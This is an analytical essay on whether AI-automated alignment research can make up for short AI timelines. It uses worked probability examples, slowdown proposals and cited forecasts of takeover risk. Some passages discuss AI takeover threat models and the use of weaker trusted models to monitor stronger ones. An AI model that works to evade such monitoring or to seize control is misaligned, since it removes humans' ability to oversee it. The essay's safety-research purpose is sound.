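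Other commenters thought this would change once AI could do research by itself. Companies might keep most of their chips for their own work, or stop selling models that had become dangerous or too valuable to share. When progress is very fast, a model only 90 days behind the best one may be much less capable. The first commenter doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power, though research on the largest models would still need a company's help.

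### What slowing down would add

Carlsmith wants developers to hold back on capabilities even if they succeed in automating alignment research. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush all this research during an intelligence explosion, when AI is improving itself very quickly. Even developers who had an alignment MVP might not have enough time to use it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", AP reports. If a slowdown extended the usable period by one or two years, AI labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers would add 1,200 or 2,400 researcher-years of alignment work at a 12% share, or 5,000 or 10,000 at a 50% share. If the extra time came before AI could help much, 600 human researchers would add only about 600 or 1,200 researcher-years.

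If labour were all that mattered, slowing down late would therefore be better. But developers would have to recognise the right moment and agree to stop just when their models were becoming most valuable. An earlier slowdown would give them more time to prepare and more room for error.

How much a slowdown helps also depends on what is slowed. In the simple model of preparation, with a β of 0.5, an extra calendar year adds only 300 researcher-years. The model assumes that when AI speeds up capabilities research less, it also speeds up alignment research less. If developers instead stopped using AI to improve capabilities but kept using it fully for alignment, m would stay at 2.5, and the extra year would add 1,500 researcher-years from the same 600 people.

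IFP, an American think tank, proposes something similar. Its version of "pacing" would set thresholds for automated research that posed severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to making automated research safer, or to building useful applications of existing AI. Only the first would directly increase alignment's share.

The amount of alignment work done is proportional to both the length of the period and the share of labour that goes to alignment. Six months at 12% gives 600 researcher-years, and 18 months at the same share gives 1,800. If half the labour went to alignment for all 18 months, the total would be 7,500. Slowing down would do much less for alignment if companies used the freed labour for something else.

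A company that slowed down alone might let a less cautious competitor overtake it. How long it could safely slow down would depend on its lead, which theft or leaks could shorten. Agreements between companies or governments could provide more time, but they take time to reach, so negotiations would have to start before the usable period began.

### What people can prepare beforehand

Developers can't easily agree on when to slow down if nobody can see how fast research is going. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposes tracking measures such as capital's share of AI research spending.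 For this model, the most useful figures would be separate estimates of c and m, taken at the same company in the same months.

Alignment researchers can also turn more problems into tasks that can be scored, and shared benchmarks such as the proposed AISafetyResearchBench could help. They can publish failed experiments, internal notes and records of their discussions, so that AI has more examples to learn from. They can set up their software now so that they can use each new model as soon as it arrives. Some of these tools would speed up capabilities research too, so the benefit depends on building ones that help alignment more than capabilities research.

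Preparation can also include theoretical work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a research agenda that humans couldn't finish for decades can be worth starting, because it can guide AIs that do research later. Without that guidance, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The post refers to theoretical subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason.

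This is a good argument for writing down a promising idea, but a weaker one for spending most of the remaining time on it if timelines are short. One commenter thought short timelines would still reduce the value of such research about tenfold, because researchers could work on current models or policy instead. If an agenda rests on a mistake, thousands of AI researchers could follow it in the wrong direction. And if company leaders have never taken the agenda seriously, they may not assign any AI labour to it.

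AI can help sooner with research agendas that people can split into short, independent tasks, but those agendas aren't necessarily important. In interpretability, for example, a method that explains about half of what a model is doing can look impressive, even though safety may depend on the last one per cent. People need to decide how complete an explanation has to be before they hand such work to AI. Otherwise, agents could produce thousands of impressive results that are no use for safety.

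Companies can also decide in advance who gets to use each new model first. One proposal is to let safety researchers use it for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. If all 10,000 researchers' worth of labour went to alignment for that month, it would provide about 830 researcher-years, more than a 12% share would provide in six months.

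## What this does to the risk assigned to short timelines

People who estimate the risk from misaligned AI often split it into premises, give each one a probability, and multiply. One such premise is that researchers will have no reliable way to align the first dangerous systems. Another is that companies and governments will neither hold those systems back nor contain the damage. Short timelines make both premises more likely, and a calculation that ignores this understates the risk. AI labour can weaken the link between short timelines and these premises, but mainly for the first.

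### One cause behind two premises

As with the ten papers that shared an assumption, multiplying overall probabilities gives the right answer only if learning that one premise is true would not change the probability of the other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if anything that defeats one defeats them all.

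Timelines connect the two premises more loosely than that, as an invented example shows. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely. The probability of a weak response is 80% under short timelines and 40% under long ones. The probability that alignment is unprepared is 20% under long timelines and, if no AI labour makes up for the lost years, 70% under short ones. The overall probabilities are then:

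weak response: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

unprepared: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

Multiplying them gives 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. The correct method is to multiply within each timeline and then average:

both, if timelines are short: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

both, if timelines are long: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

both, overall: 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.32

The probability that alignment is unprepared and institutions respond weakly is 32%. Multiplying the separate probabilities, 45% and 60%, gives too low a figure because a weak response is evidence that timelines are short. Short timelines account for 40 percentage points of the 60% probability of a weak response, so someone who learns that institutions have responded weakly should raise the probability of short timelines from a half to two thirds. The probability that alignment is unprepared then rises from 45% to about 53%, and 60% of 53% is 32%.

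The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply in this second way in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four things that could save humanity: a technical barrier to very powerful AI, a ban on it, alignment, and oversight that catches misaligned systems. For each, they ask how likely it is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working at that point, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. A forecaster using this method has to judge each later protection in a world where the earlier ones have already failed, which is probably a world with little time.

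### What AI labour changes

Now suppose half the probability of short timelines comes from AI speeding up research, and the other half from dangerous systems being near even at the unaided pace. If β is 1 in the accelerated half, alignment researchers there get as much done as they would under long timelines, so the probability of being unprepared is 20% instead of 70%. Across all short timelines it is:

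0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The probability that both premises hold is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.04, or 22%. The overall probability of being unprepared is now 32.5%, so multiplying the premises' separate probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.325, or 19.5%. If all short timelines come from acceleration, the probability of being unprepared is 20% whatever the timeline, and both methods give 12%.

| Source of short timelines | Unprepared, if timelines are short | Both premises hold | By multiplication | Both hold, if timelines are short |
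|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any source, β = 0 | 70% | 32% | 27% | 56% |
| Half from acceleration, β = 1 | 45% | 22% | 19.5% | 36% |
| All from acceleration, β = 1 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 16% |

The error from multiplying the two premises' probabilities is the product of four numbers: the probability of short timelines, the probability of long timelines, and the amount by which short timelines raise the probability of each premise. In the top row, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05, or five percentage points. In the bottom row, short timelines no longer raise the probability of being unprepared, so the error is zero.

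Short timelines still increase the risk in the bottom row. Both premises hold with probability 16% if timelines are short and 8% if they are long, because institutions are twice as likely to respond weakly when timelines are short. Exact multiplication means only that timelines no longer make the two premises correlated.

A β between 0 and 1 gives an intermediate probability. If the probability of being unprepared falls in proportion to the preparation that AI adds, the probability that both premises hold is 32% minus 20 percentage points times β times the accelerated share of short timelines. A very rough range for β, based on the poll of Anthropic's alignment managers, is 0.1 to 0.4. With that range and a share of one half, the probability is 28–31%, which would mean that AI labour has so far done little to change the risk. The fall need not be proportional, though. If the problem takes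 a fixed amount of research, extra work may make no difference until the total reaches that amount, and then a very large difference.

The example also treats equal researcher-years as equal preparation, which is wrong if the remaining work must be done in sequence or contains errors that nobody has caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI may help make AI safer, but they expect danger and safety to grow at fluctuating relative rates, with some new capabilities arriving before any safeguard for them. A field with an average β of 1 could therefore still be unprepared when a dangerous capability arrives. Their argument concerns survival over thousands of years, in which the risk from many dangerous periods would add up. It has less force for a single transition to powerful AI, though one badly timed gap might still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

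### Why the reason for an early date matters

Suppose a forecaster starts in the middle row, assigning a 50% chance to long timelines, 25% to short timelines because the systems are near, and 25% to short timelines because of acceleration with a β of 1. New evidence then moves 20 percentage points from long timelines to short ones.

Evidence that the systems are nearer than the forecaster thought raises the probability that both premises hold from 22% to 31.6%. Evidence that AI speeds up research more than expected raises it only to 23.6%. Both kinds of evidence bring the forecaster's probability of short timelines to 70%, but the first raises the risk six times as much.

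Some evidence could lower the risk without moving the date. If the forecaster learns that the early date depends more on automation than it seemed, and moves ten percentage points from nearness to acceleration, the probability of both premises falls from 22% to 18%. This response would be reasonable only if the forecaster had grounds for a high β. With a β of 0, the two kinds of short timeline leave alignment equally unprepared, so the reason for the early date doesn't affect this calculation.

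Risk depends much less on dates in an actual forecast than in the invented example. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% if in the 2030s, and 45% if after 2060. elifland called these estimates exploratory, and reasoned in part that people might solve alignment with a lot of help from weaker AIs, and that longer timelines could, under some assumptions, leave less time to study strong systems. A world with decades of warning but only a few months of useful AI labour might be less prepared than one would expect from the length of its timeline.

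### Institutions still need calendar time

Automated alignment research does not by itself make a legislature vote sooner or two governments trust each other. Officials have to understand a new method before they can require it, and companies have to agree to use it. Short timelines also leave less time for small accidents that might persuade people to act before a large one happens. This is why, in the example, the probability of a weak response under short timelines stays at 80% for any value of β.

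AI could help institutions too, by analysing proposals, drafting rules or checking whether companies comply. Suppose this lowered the probability of a weak response under short timelines from 80% to 60%. With a β of 0, the probability that both premises hold would fall from 32% to 25%. If all short timelines came from acceleration and β was 1, it would fall only from 12% to 10%. Faster institutions would therefore reduce this probability most where alignment research has not kept up.

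Acceleration may also make the response weaker, since officials would have less time between a warning and the next, more capable system. If the probability of a weak response were 90% in a world where all short timelines came from acceleration, the probability that both premises hold would rise from 12% to 13%. The increase is small because alignment would be well prepared in most of those worlds. If β were 0, the same assumption would raise the probability from 32% to 35.5%.

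Factors other than timelines can also connect the premises. Dung and Mai list seven conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques at once. One is extreme or sudden growth in capabilities, because a technique may work up to some level of capability and fail beyond it. Very fast automated research could produce such growth, which would leave alignment unprepared even after as many researcher-years of work as under long timelines. Another condition is that developers may be unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system. A race between companies could make them less willing to bear it and governments slower to restrain them. In either case the two premises would tend to be true together, and multiplying their overall probabilities would understate the risk even with a β of 1.

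### Where effort counts most

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, disputes the common view that high risk under short timelines is a reason to concentrate on them. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

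The usual case for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people are preparing for them and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds that money, staff and knowledge can grow before a later deadline. Its note cites past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, which has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk. At those rates, the community's resources would grow about two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

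Preventing a takeover also does more good if the future it saves is better. Each of the two authors estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or society locking in bad values. One estimated that the 2035 future would be about 30% more valuable than the 2027 one, and the other about 50%. On these figures, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. But they say they could easily have ranked the two futures the other way on another day, so the estimates are weak evidence that the 2035 future would be better.

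Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work on takeover risk now should probably focus on shorter timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on timelines of ten years or more.

The invented example helps explain the split. Suppose the long timeline is 2035 and a group can remove a tenth of the risk in either case. With a β of 0, the group lowers the risk by 5.6 percentage points under short timelines and 0.8 under long ones, so short timelines are clearly the better focus. If all short timelines come from acceleration and β is 1, the figures are 1.6 and 0.8. Short timelines are still the better focus for people who would contribute the same amount in either case. For a funder whose effect doubles by 2035, the two reductions are equal, and the long timeline becomes the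 better focus because the future is more valuable there. A high β therefore lowers the risk and also weakens the case for concentrating on short timelines.

### Slower takeoffs and AI labour

The same note is also relevant to whether AI labour can make preparation independent of when full automation arrives. Forethought expects that if full automation comes by 2027, people will have little time to use human-level AI workers before superintelligence arrives. If full automation comes by 2045, they may be able to use a lot of this labour during the takeoff, the period in which AI becomes vastly more capable.

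Later takeoffs are likely to be slower for two reasons. Better software, better chip designs and more chip factories can each speed up AI progress, and developers will probably automate the fastest of these processes first. Also, if improvements in AI are hard to find, powerful AI takes longer to arrive and improves more slowly afterwards.

This weakens the claim that AI labour makes up for lost years, because the world with the most human preparation would also have AI workers for the longest time. How much that matters depends on β. Suppose a takeoff covers ten years' worth of capabilities progress, and 600 human researchers work on alignment throughout.

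| Length of takeoff | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 600 | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| 5 years | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

The slower takeoff adds 1,200 researcher-years if β is 0.5 and none if β is 1. Forethought also gives a reason to expect a lower β when takeoff is fast. The most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and help align stronger ones, and these methods work less well if the stronger models pull ahead quickly. The example therefore requires a high β in the accelerated worlds, where a high β may be least likely.

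According to the note, however, if superintelligence comes soon, developers are more likely to build it like today's models, which may be unusually easy to align. Short timelines would then raise the probability of being unprepared by less than a count of years or researcher-years suggests. Forethought still thinks takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines.

Delaying AI would not necessarily slow the takeoff, even though late dates and slow takeoffs tend to go together. This is partly because hard research problems cause both, and a pause would not make those problems harder. If developers waited eight years and then resumed with the same methods, they might still have only a few months to use AI labour. The wait would give institutions eight more years to prepare and human researchers eight more years to work, but both would have to use that time before the takeoff began.
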